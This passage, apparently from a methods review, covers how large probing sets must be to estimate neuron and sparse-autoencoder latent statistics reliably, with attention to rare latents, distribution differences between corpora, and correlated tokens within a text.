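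AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random input with the concept produces a higher value in the neuron than a random input without it. Each input takes part in many comparisons, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, instead use McDiarmid's inequality, which covers any quantity that a single input can change only slightly. If n₁ inputs have the concept and n₀ don't, changing one input of the first kind moves AUROC by at most 1/n₁, and changing one of the second kind moves it by at most 1/n₀. The result has the same form as Hoeffding's, with N replaced by

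n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) = ρ(1 − ρ)N,

where ρ is the share of inputs with the concept. Even when half the inputs have the concept, AUROC needs four times as many inputs as accuracy. For a rare concept, the expression is almost equal to the number of inputs that have it.

Yan and colleagues simulate a common concept as well as the rare one described earlier, which is present on 0.1% of inputs. The common concept is present on 5% of inputs, the neuron is active on 5%, and the two occur together on 3%. Under their error limits, each score needs about 2,120 inputs of the kind it uses, given a list of 1,000 concepts, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence. The table gives the average size of a probing set that contains that many in each case, assuming that all 1,000 concepts have the frequencies given.

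| Score | Inputs that it uses | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 2,120 | 2,120 |
| IoU | Neuron active or concept present | 30,300 | 42,300 |
| Precision | Neuron active | 42,400 | 42,400 |
| Recall | Concept present | 42,400 | 2.1 million |
| AUROC | Equivalent to ρ(1 − ρ)N | 44,600 | 2.1 million |

The 2.1 million inputs for AUROC are close to Kutomanov's two million only by coincidence. The AUROC figure comes from the rarity of a concept and Kutomanov's comes from the number of weights, and neither factor affects the other figure.

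Yan and colleagues simulated 1,000 random datasets of each size and recorded the largest error among the most accurate 95% of estimates. Accuracy had the smallest errors in both cases. For the rare concept, recall and AUROC had much larger errors than precision and IoU, as expected from the table. A probing set of 10,000 inputs has only about ten with the rare concept, so an estimate of recall would typically be off by about 0.1. The same set has about 500 activating inputs, so an estimate of precision would usually be within about 0.01 of the true value.

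But for the common concept, AUROC had smaller errors than IoU, precision or recall, even though it has the highest requirement in the table. This is probably because the simulated neuron has only two values, zero and one. If ties count as half, AUROC is then the average of recall and the share of concept-free inputs that leave the neuron inactive. That share hardly varies between samples, so AUROC's error is about half that of recall. The theoretical error limits are upper limits, so their order need not match that of the actual errors.

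A second simulation tested the whole search. Yan and colleagues generated 1,000 concepts with frequencies between one in 10,000 and one in ten, picked the concept with the highest estimated score, and measured how far its true score fell below the highest true score. Over 1,000 repetitions, this shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N for every type of score, as the theorem predicts. It was smallest for accuracy and second smallest for AUROC.

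### Why accuracy says little about a rare concept

Accuracy converges quickly partly because it differs little between concepts. In the second simulation, about two-thirds of the concepts are present on fewer than 1% of inputs. If a neuron is active on 5% of inputs, each of these concepts has an accuracy between 0.94 and 0.96, whether the neuron always responds to it or never does. Choosing the wrong one of these concepts therefore lowers accuracy by at most 0.02.

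The rare concept in the first simulation has an accuracy of 0.9508. A concept that is never present would have an accuracy of 0.95, because it agrees with the neuron whenever the neuron is inactive. An estimate with an error of 0.05 can't distinguish the two concepts. A probing set of 2,120 inputs contains the rare concept only about twice on average, and about 12% of such sets don't contain it. The guarantee still holds for those sets, because such a rare concept hardly affects the accuracy.

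Comparing the two labels directly works better. They differ only on inputs with the rare concept, so a researcher can check whether the neuron is usually active on those inputs. Ten of them would normally be enough to tell which label fits better, and a random sample of about 10,000 inputs would contain that many. Estimating recall to within 0.05 for 1,000 concepts this rare would take many more inputs.

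*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* confirms the weakness of accuracy on real neurons. In one test, the researchers took the correct concept for a neuron and removed half of its labels at random, which should lower the score. Accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of neurons, while IoU fell for 94%. In another test, they doubled the number of labels by adding false ones at random. Accuracy fell for 70% of neurons, and IoU fell for almost all. To count as reliable, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in each test.

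The other scores in the table each failed one of the tests. Precision never fell when the researchers added false labels, so it can't detect a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to dogs. Recall and AUROC fell for only about half of the neurons when labels were missing, so they often can't detect a label that is too narrow. (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round and lists this form of AUROC as "inverse AUC".)

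IoU is therefore the safest of the five, though it needs about 42,000 inputs in the rare case. Even an error of 0.05 is too large there, because an estimate that far off can't show whether the neuron responds to the concept at all. The true IoU is 0.018, and it could not exceed 0.02 for any concept this rare, since the neuron is active on fifty times as many inputs as contain the concept.

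## The case for millions: neurons that are rarely active

An error of 0.05 is too large for rarely active neurons, just as it is for rare concepts. Suppose a latent is active on one token in a million. A probing set of 2,585 tokens has a 99.7% chance of containing no activations, and the resulting estimate of zero easily meets the guarantee. To learn more about the latent, researchers have to see it active, and rarer latents require more inputs.

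### One hundred activations

Among N independent inputs, the number of activations averages Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative standard error, the typical error as a share of the true frequency:

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p.

The precision therefore depends on Np, the number of activations. One hundred activations give a relative standard error of about 10%, whether they come from ten thousand inputs or a hundred million. Collecting one hundred activations takes about 100/p inputs.

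| Activation frequency | Inputs for 100 activations | Relative standard error with 2 million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 71% |

The last column uses roughly the number of inputs that Kutomanov recommends. That is plenty for a neuron active on one input in a thousand, but a latent active on one input in a million would activate only about twice.

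A standard error of 10% means that the estimate falls within 10% of the truth about two times in three. For 95% confidence, the usual normal approximation requires about 384 activations. A strict guarantee comes from the Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality that takes p into account:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ηp) ≤ 2e^(−η²Np/3),

where η is the relative error, up to 1. With η = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires 1,107 activations, or about 1.1 million inputs at p = 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality would require 184 million for the same guarantee, because it allows for values that vary as much as the tosses of a fair coin, while a rarely active neuron is nearly always at zero. Covering all 2,048 neurons of a layer at 99% confidence takes 3,877 activations of each, or about 3.9 million inputs if the rarest neuron is active on one input in a thousand.

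Researchers don't know p in advance, but they can keep adding inputs until a neuron has been active 100 times, which gives a relative error of about 10% whatever p is. Rarity also explains why recall and AUROC needed 2.1 million inputs for a concept present in one input in a thousand.

### Overlap between rarely active neurons

The Jaccard distance between two neurons uses only the inputs that activate at least one of them. Each of these inputs either activates both neurons or doesn't, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the shared fraction, with N replaced by the number of such inputs, n. A layer of 2,048 neurons has 2,096,128 pairs. Estimating all their distances to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes

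n ≥ ln(2 × 2,096,128/0.01) / (2 × 0.05²) = 19.85/0.005 ≈ 3,970

inputs for each pair. If only one input in a thousand activates at least one of the two neurons, the probing set needs about 4 million inputs. With two million, the guaranteed error would be about 0.07.

The number of tokens needed depends much less on the number of pairs than on how rarely the latents are active. An autoencoder with about a million latents has 550 billion pairs, yet n, the required number of tokens that activate at least one latent of a pair, rises only to about 6,470. But if only one token in 100,000 does this, collecting 6,470 of them requires about 650 million tokens in total. This helps explain why *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* used as many as 100 million tokens to match neurons, although that study compared activation values, not just signatures.

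Some comparisons use far fewer inputs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches the latents of a new kind of autoencoder to those of a standard one over 128,000 tokens. A latent counts as novel if its smallest Jaccard distance from any standard latent is above 0.9, and as shared if that distance is below 0.5. The typical novel latent was active on 0.8% to 1.0% of tokens, and the typical shared latent on at least 2.5%. Matching latents for activation frequency accounted for a substantial part of the apparent novelty, so some latents probably looked new partly because they were rarer. Even so, a latent active on 0.8% of tokens has about 1,000 activations in this set, enough to tell a distance of 0.9 from one of 0.5, while a latent active on one token in 10,000 has only about 13.

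### The rule of three

When a neuron stays inactive on the whole probing set, its estimated frequency is zero and the relative error has no meaning. The inputs still put an upper limit on its true frequency, p. The neuron stays inactive on N independent inputs with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−Np). This probability falls to 5% when Np = ln 20, or about 3. After N inputs without an activation, a researcher can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

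Showing that a single neuron is active on fewer than one input in a million takes 3 million inputs. To show this for m neurons at once, the union bound replaces the 3 with ln(m/δ), which is 10.6 for a layer of 2,048 neurons at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

Voita and colleagues used over 5 million tokens for most of their study of OPT models, but over 20 million to look for dead neurons. They added more Wikipedia, mathematics and code, and new material such as medical abstracts, legal texts and European Parliament proceedings. The larger set makes a rarely active neuron less likely to look dead. A neuron active on one token in 3 million has a 19% chance of staying inactive on 5 million independent tokens, but only about a 0.1% chance on 20 million. By the rule of three, a neuron that stayed inactive throughout the larger set is active on fewer than about one token in 6.7 million.

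The models ranged from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Dead neurons appeared only in the first half of each network. Larger models tended to have more of them, and the remaining neurons in those models were active less often. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It applies a rescaling step called layer normalisation after each block of the network, while the other models apply it before, and Voita and colleagues suspect that this difference is the reason.

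Some of the "dead" neurons may be active, but very rarely. The layers with the most dead neurons were also the ones where the other neurons were active least often, as we would expect if some neurons in those layers activate too rarely to be detected in 20 million tokens. Many neurons in these early layers respond to particular words. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that each detect between one and five tokens, such as the variants of "weather". A neuron that responds only to a word missing from the probing set would look dead.

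The rule of three assumes independent inputs, but tokens from the same text can be far from independent. Voita and colleagues found neurons that are active only at the first few positions of a text. For a neuron that can respond only to the opening token, N is the number of texts. If each text is 2,048 tokens long, the length they used to study position, 20 million tokens give an N of less than 10,000.

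### Dead and nearly dead latents

Sparse autoencoders are designed to have rarely active latents, and larger ones usually have rarer latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep only the k largest latent values on each token and set the rest to zero. If all k are positive, the average latent is active on k/n of tokens, where n is the number of latents, so doubling n with k fixed halves the average. With k = 64 and a million latents, the average is about one token in 16,000, and many latents will be active much less often.

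Bricken and colleagues recorded their 4,096 latents on 100 million tokens, taking only ten from each text, which reduces the dependence between tokens. They found 168 latents that were never active and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups, 11% of the total, from further analysis. One token in a million is 100 activations in this sample, so the excluded latents are also those whose frequencies the researchers could measure only with a relative error of more than about 10%.

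In another of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, the latents formed two clusters, with activation frequencies of around one in 100,000 and one in ten million. The researchers could make sense of almost all the latents in the more active cluster but almost none in the rarer one. They thought the rarer cluster was probably an artefact of training the autoencoder and not a real property of the model. They also found that with longer training, more of these latents died completely.

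Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work on another small model and reported the results in a comment on the paper. More than half of the latents in Nanda's autoencoder were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these had nearly the same incoming weights. One input activated 95% of them. The direction these weights shared appeared again when Nanda retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, which suggested that it was a real property of the model. Because these latents were nearly copies of one detector, a single input could change thousands of estimated frequencies at once.

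But some rare latents are not artefacts. As Bricken and colleagues trained larger autoencoders on the same model, they kept finding new latents at lower frequencies, and took this as a sign that the model represents more than they had found. They thought finding the rare latents of much larger models might require training on a substantial fraction of those models' training text.

Later work uses different sets of tokens to decide which latents are dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens. By this definition, 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. Without preventive measures, the share in their experiments reached 90%. Some of the 7% may have been only rarely active. A latent active on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of staying inactive over any 10 million tokens, so if 19% of the latents were this rare,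 they would account for the whole 7%.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses the same window of 10 million tokens for autoencoders trained on longer stretches of text, and reports that fewer than 0.025% of latents were inactive. Few latents can therefore be very rare. If even 1% of them were active on an average of one token in 10 million, about 0.37% of all latents would have been inactive in a typical window.

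*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest probing set, with 1.5 billion tokens that weren't used for training. It studies a language model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, using autoencoders with 1,048,576 latents trained on three of the model's layers. Every latent was active at least once on the probing set. If a thousand of them had been active on an average of one token in a billion, about 220 would have stayed inactive.

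| Work | Tokens | Units inactive throughout | Upper limit on the frequency of one such unit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 7% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 10 million | under 0.025% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Voita and colleagues | over 20 million | over 70% in some layers | 1 in 6.7 million |
| Bricken and colleagues | 100 million | 4% | 1 in 33 million |
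| Zhuo and colleagues | 1.5 billion | none | no inactive units |

The percentages can't be used to rank the networks or training methods, because a longer recording would show that some apparently dead units are only rarely active. The limits are also calculated as if tokens were independent, so the true limits are somewhat higher.

### How many tokens researchers use to describe latents

Describing what a latent responds to requires examples of it being active. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, has a dashboard for each one, showing its activation frequency and a description written by a language model. The dashboard for one latent of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, uses 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The latent responds to references to samples and sample sizes in scientific text, and is active on 0.090% of tokens. At that rate, it would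 be active about 4,200 times in these prompts, enough to measure its frequency to within a few per cent.

A similar latent in the older model GPT-2 Small has a frequency of 0.076%. Its Neuronpedia dashboard uses 24,576 prompts of the same length, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent active on one token in a million would be active only about three times in this smaller set and five times in the larger one. These dashboards round frequencies to three decimal places, so they would show its frequency as 0.000%.

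Automated pipelines, in which one language model writes descriptions and a model then tests them, vary even more. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) draws 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, from each source of text. It gives the describing model the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly. Of 300 latents sampled at random for the small model Pythia-160M, 258 were active on at least one passage from the main source. Only 143 had at least ten activating passages, so the other 115 had to be described from fewer examples.

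These figures are surprising at first because the autoencoder keeps an average of 160 of its 16,384 latents active on each token, so the average latent should be active about 3,100 times in 320,000 tokens. Evidently a minority of very active latents account for much of the total. For the larger model Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues had to sample 2,000 latents to find 244 that were active on the same source, though they also set a high threshold for counting a latent as active.

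*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses about 500,000 tokens to write descriptions, with up to 30 activating examples per latent, and another 500,000 to test them, with up to 50. A latent would have to be active on about one token in 10,000 to supply 50 examples. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which studies autoencoders trained for a particular subject, records latent activations on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. It considers only latents with at least 250 examples, which excludes most of those active on fewer than about one token in 200,000.

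For each probing set, the following table gives the frequency at which a latent would be active ten times on average. A latent would need to be active about 1.6 times as often to have a 95% chance of at least ten activations.

| Work | Tokens | Frequency giving ten activations |
|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | 320,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for writing | 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
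| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | 3.1 million | 1 in 310,000 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 4.7 million | 1 in 470,000 |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | 49 million | 1 in 4.9 million |
| *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* | 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 1 in 150 million |

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* measures how often latents are active, which doesn't require ten examples. Its 100 million tokens are just enough to measure the frequency of a latent that is active on one token in a million to 10%.

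Small probing sets also limit which latents researchers can evaluate, because they can't score a latent that never activates on the set. An autoencoder's average score therefore covers mainly its more active latents, and it will be too favourable if rarely active latents are harder to describe.

### Whether very rare units matter

Studying rare units might not be worth the effort, because a latent active on one token in a million has little effect on average performance. If removing it made the correct next token a hundred times less likely whenever the latent would have been active, the model's average prediction error (the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) would rise by less than 0.000005.

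Rarer latents also appear to be less reliable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares stable latents, which reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random starting point, with unstable ones, which don't. The unstable latents are active less often on average. Their descriptions more often mention superficial triggers, such as punctuation or fragments of words, and 4.5 times as many stable latents as unstable ones get a perfect score when a language model tests their descriptions. Together with the meaningless rare cluster that Bricken and colleagues found, this suggests that many rare latents reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

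However, this evidence doesn't show that rare latents are unimportant. A rare latent has few activations to learn from, so it may turn out differently in each training run even if the model does represent something rare. Gao and colleagues note that if autoencoders keep growing faster than the number of training tokens, the number of tokens each latent learns from will approach zero. Some rare latents also have clear meanings. Zhuo and colleagues describe one that is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, a standard method of finding an item in a sorted list.

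Safety researchers have a particular reason to study rare units, because a model may almost never show a dangerous behaviour. If a model processes a billion tokens a day, a latent that is active on one token in a million is active about a thousand times a day. Anthropic researchers have found latents related to deception and dangerous content in one of the company's larger models, and their results suggest that autoencoders must be larger to have separate latents for rarer concepts. Average prediction error would hardly show whether a rare latent matters.

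Among ordinary neurons, Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, identified a group with an exceptionally strong influence on how language models predict rare tokens. These neurons tend to be active together. Performance on rare material can therefore depend heavily on particular neurons. But a neuron that helps to predict rare tokens needn't be rarely active itself, so the result supports the argument only indirectly.

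Researchers can usually ignore very rare units when they study a model's average performance, but not when they study rare behaviour. How often a rare unit is active doesn't show whether it is important, so they have to test what it does when it is active, for instance by setting it to zero and measuring the change in the model's output. Twenty examples may be enough to reveal a large effect, but for a latent that is active on one token in a million, finding 20 takes about 20 million tokens of randomly chosen text.

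## The case that the source of the inputs matters more than their number

All the counts so far assume that the inputs come from the distribution a researcher cares about. If they come from another distribution, adding inputs makes an estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the right value. For the toy neuron, two million inputs with x₁ averaging 0 would give a frequency of 33%, to within about 0.1 percentage points, even if the researcher wanted the frequency when x₁ averages 1, which is 67%.

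If p is the frequency under the distribution of interest and p′ the frequency under the distribution that supplied the inputs, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ |p̂ − p′| + |p′ − p|.

Only the first term on the right shrinks as N grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, it falls below 0.05 after 738 inputs, at 95% confidence. If the two frequencies differ by 0.05, the first term is then the smaller part of the error, and more inputs reduce only that part. If they differ by 0.01, the first term becomes the smaller part after 18,445 inputs.

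Some conclusions still hold when the source of the inputs changes. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) extends a classic bound on sample size to rules that depend on only a few features of the input. A rule learned on one distribution carries over to another if the two overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the learned rule uses, even if they differ in every other way. A label such as "the word *weather*" should therefore hold in any collection of texts that uses the word in similar ways, even if the neuron fires more or less often. But researchers don't know which features a neuron depends on until they have studied it.

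### One neuron, three descriptions

The best-known evidence comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through BERT: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces at a marker opening the sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. These numbers can be negative, so the researchers ranked sentences by value instead of using a threshold.

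Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 had its highest values on questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the neuron's top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. If the sentences were independent, even the smallest of these corpora would be enough to estimate, to within 0.6 percentage points, how often the neuron exceeds a given threshold. But adding more Quora questions would probably have turned up more questions about songs rather than the patterns found in the other corpora.

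To see how common such patterns are, annotators examined sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, and others contained random sentences. The rest contained the strongest sentences for a random direction, which is a random weighted mixture of all 768 numbers. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were random.

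| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't just imagining the patterns they found elsewhere. But the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, which isn't a unit of the network, looked just as meaningful as a neuron's. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a role of its own. Across the four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, where a neuron with one consistent meaning would have had one. The samples were small, with five to eight sets of neuron sentences from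 each corpus.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from using the 768 numbers, so the most extreme Quora questions and the most extreme sentences from novels lie in different regions of the space.

BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from zero to one, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 when annotators had seen a pattern and by 0.010 when they hadn't. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are so low that it's hard to tell how much of the illusion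 this clustering explains.

The remaining cause is human error. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences are a further complication, because the 1% of Quora questions that lie farthest from the rest fill 48% of top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appears in the top ten of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of questions.

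Most of the trends linking neurons to words in one corpus did not appear in all the others, but some did. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, although chance would produce almost none.

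### Disputes and a parallel in images

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity, meaning that a neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. If so, each corpus reveals part of the neuron's behaviour, and researchers can combine the parts. If the patterns come from the corpora instead, combining them produces a longer description that is still wrong. The random directions don't settle this, because a random mixture of 768 numbers would also respond slightly to many things.

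Evidence from images counts against polysemanticity as a general explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network, using the same method on two probing sets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The two sets gave very different labels for 60 of the neurons. Neuron 239, for instance, was labelled "pool-table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. If such neurons responded to both concepts, the label from one set should also score well on the other, but it usually scored below the method's cutoff for a match.

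Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the image distributions cause the disagreements. Dogs, for example, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. Such a difference can change a label's score even if the neuron responds to dogs in the same way. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of images with a dog and 2% of images without one. Its intersection over union with "dog" is 0.78 at Pascal's base rate and 0.18 at ADE20k's, and adding more images at these base rates would not make the two scores equal. However, some of the 60 disagreements may come from having too few images, since ADE20k would contain only about 100 dogs.

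In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that a mixed corpus may avoid the illusion. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a public collection that includes code, books and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. In the 50 sets they tabulate, the prompts always came from at least two parts of the Pile, and typically from about four. They also chose neurons whose outgoing weights match a particular word, so they had a good idea of what each neuron did to the output before looking at any inputs.

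Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text. The BERT results suggest that this could happen often. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest values in one corpus with its ten highest in another, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the top ten from the pooled corpora would all come from one corpus, and the pattern in the other would go unnoticed. A mixed corpus protects against choosing a single narrow source, but researchers still need to examine its parts separately.

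### Ways of drawing inputs

Researchers can also generate inputs instead of collecting them. Kutomanov compares four ways to fill a probing set.

| Method | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | Inputs like those the network handles in practice | Gaps, biases and near-duplicates in the dataset |
| Random points | A chosen box, or a normal distribution fitted to data | Many points may resemble no real input |
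| Latin hypercube sampling | The full range of every coordinate | Combinations of many coordinates |
| Low-discrepancy sequences | The whole box, with fewer gaps and clusters than random points | The advantage fades well above 100 dimensions |

Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each coordinate into N equal strips and places one point in each. Low-discrepancy sequences, such as Sobol sequences, use a fixed calculation to spread points evenly. Their error can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for random points. Kutomanov recommends these structured methods for studying an architecture in general, existing data for studying behaviour in practice, and a combination for a full analysis.

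Even coverage works well in Kutomanov's own test, where the inputs are points in a square and the networks learn to recognise an ellipse. The ellipse takes up 9.4% of the square, so about 1,500 of the 16,000 points fall inside it.

In 512 dimensions, real data can occupy a tiny part of the box. Suppose real inputs fill the middle 90% of each coordinate's range. They would then fill 81% of the square in two dimensions, but only 0.9⁵¹², or about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, of the volume in 512. Two million evenly spread points would almost certainly all miss that region.

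Real coordinates also vary together, and covering each one evenly doesn't reproduce that. Consider a neuron with 512 equal weights of 1/√512 and a constant of −1. If its incoming numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, it is active on 16% of inputs. If each number keeps that distribution but they are jointly normal with a correlation of just 0.05 between every pair, the variance of the weighted sum rises from 1 to 26.55, and the neuron is active on 42% of inputs. A normal distribution fitted to data would capture these correlations, but it would miss any clusters, as well as the exact zeros that are common in the outputs of a ReLU layer.

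Artificial inputs can show what a neuron does on inputs that no dataset contains, but they don't replace unfamiliar real data. Zhang and colleagues note that testing on artificial inputs far from real data measures something different from testing on real classes held out from training. A latent that correctly stays inactive on unfamiliar inputs may still be poor at detecting its own concept.

For language models, another option is to let the model write the inputs. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on such text, on the hypothesis that their latents become unreliable when the training text is too unlike what the model has learned. But self-generated text reflects what the model tends to write, which may differ from what its users type.

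### What a token is worth

Even from the right source, tokens provide less information than the same number of independent tokens would, because tokens from the same text are related. A neuron that responds to chess may be active on many tokens in an article about chess and on none in most other texts.

Let r be the correlation between the neuron's signature entries at two tokens of the same prompt. If each prompt has m tokens and different prompts are independent, the variance of the estimated frequency is

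p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The bracket appears because each token shares some of its variation with the m − 1 others in its prompt. Statisticians call it the design effect. It comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys that sample whole neighbourhoods, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts grouped by author. Dividing N by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent inputs that would be equally precise:

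N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With two million tokens in prompts of 128 tokens and an illustrative r of 0.05, the bracket is 7.35 and the effective sample size is about 272,000. It would be two million if r were 0 and 15,625, the number of prompts, if r were 1.

Researchers can estimate r from the signatures. Let q be the chance that another random token from the same prompt activates the neuron, given that one token does. Then r = (q − p)/(1 − p), which is close to q when the neuron is rarely active. For such a neuron, an r of 0.05 means activations come in groups of about seven. One hundred activations therefore give about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the relative error of the frequency is 27% instead of 10%.

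*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) provides the closest measured values. It studies whether scores fall above or below a threshold, using 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, each scored by a model that finds names in text. The correlation between sentences from the same document in whether they scored above the threshold was 0.135 when the threshold was the median score and 0.027 when it was the 95th percentile. About 1,000 sentences, drawn as whole documents, were equivalent to 217 independent sentences at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile. The same probing set can therefore have a different effective size for each neuron and threshold.

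The correlation must also be calculated from the signatures, not the raw values. In another of Noonan's datasets, with questions grouped by paragraph, the estimated correlation was about zero for the raw scores, but the correlation was 0.064 for whether a score exceeded the 90th percentile.

The following table applies Noonan's two document correlations and two illustrative values to two million tokens. Noonan measured sentences, so the correlations for a neuron's tokens could be quite different.

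| Correlation r | Effective size, 128-token prompts | Effective size, 1,024-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 881,000 | 178,000 |
| 0.027 | 452,000 | 70,000 |
| 0.05 | 272,000 | 38,000 |
| 0.135 | 110,000 | 14,000 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because r is an average over all pairs of tokens and would be lower in long prompts if distant tokens are less alike.

Studies of language models suggest that r also depends on the layer and the latent. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that a layer's activations at different positions in a text are correlated in all five models they tested, and generally more strongly in deeper layers. Part of the correlation remained when they shuffled the positions within each text, because that part reflects how active each latent is in the text as a whole. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga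 and Jamnik (2026) compared ordinary documents with sequences of sentences taken from different documents. After a latent activates, its signal fades more slowly in the ordinary documents, at a rate that varies widely between latents.

Choosing tokens that are far apart in one text doesn't make them independent, because latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions across a text (*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, 2026).

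Using more texts and taking fewer tokens from each is more effective. At r = 0.05, the 100 million tokens that Bricken and colleagues recorded, ten from each text, would be equivalent to 69 million independent ones, compared with 13.6 million if they had taken 128 from each text. Lengthening the prompts in a fixed collection soon stops helping. With 15,625 prompts and the same r, the effective size can never exceed 312,500.

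A researcher who doesn't know r can still get a strict guarantee by counting prompts. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the share of a prompt's tokens that activate a neuron is between 0 and 1, and the shares in separate prompts are independent. For the layer of 2,048 neurons, 2,585 independent prompts of equal length are enough to keep the error within 0.05 with 99% confidence, however strongly the tokens within each prompt depend on one another. At 128 tokens each, that is about 331,000 tokens.

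### Why the number still matters, and how to check the source

Even a good source must provide enough inputs, especially for latents that activate rarely and in clusters. Covering many kinds of text also takes more inputs. If medical text makes up 1% of a mixed corpus, two million tokens include only 20,000 medical ones, and a latent active on one in a thousand of those would activate on about 20.

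For neurons that are active fairly often, though, enough inputs are easy to collect, and their source deserves more attention. It takes 2,862 independent inputs from each of four corpora, or 11,448 in total, to estimate how often each of the 2,048 neurons is active in each corpus, with 99% confidence that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true frequency. If a neuron's estimated frequencies in two of the corpora differ by more than 0.1, sampling error can't explain the difference.

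Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison across several datasets. To test a neuron's label this way, researchers would collect the strongest examples from each corpus separately and check whether they suggest the same concept.

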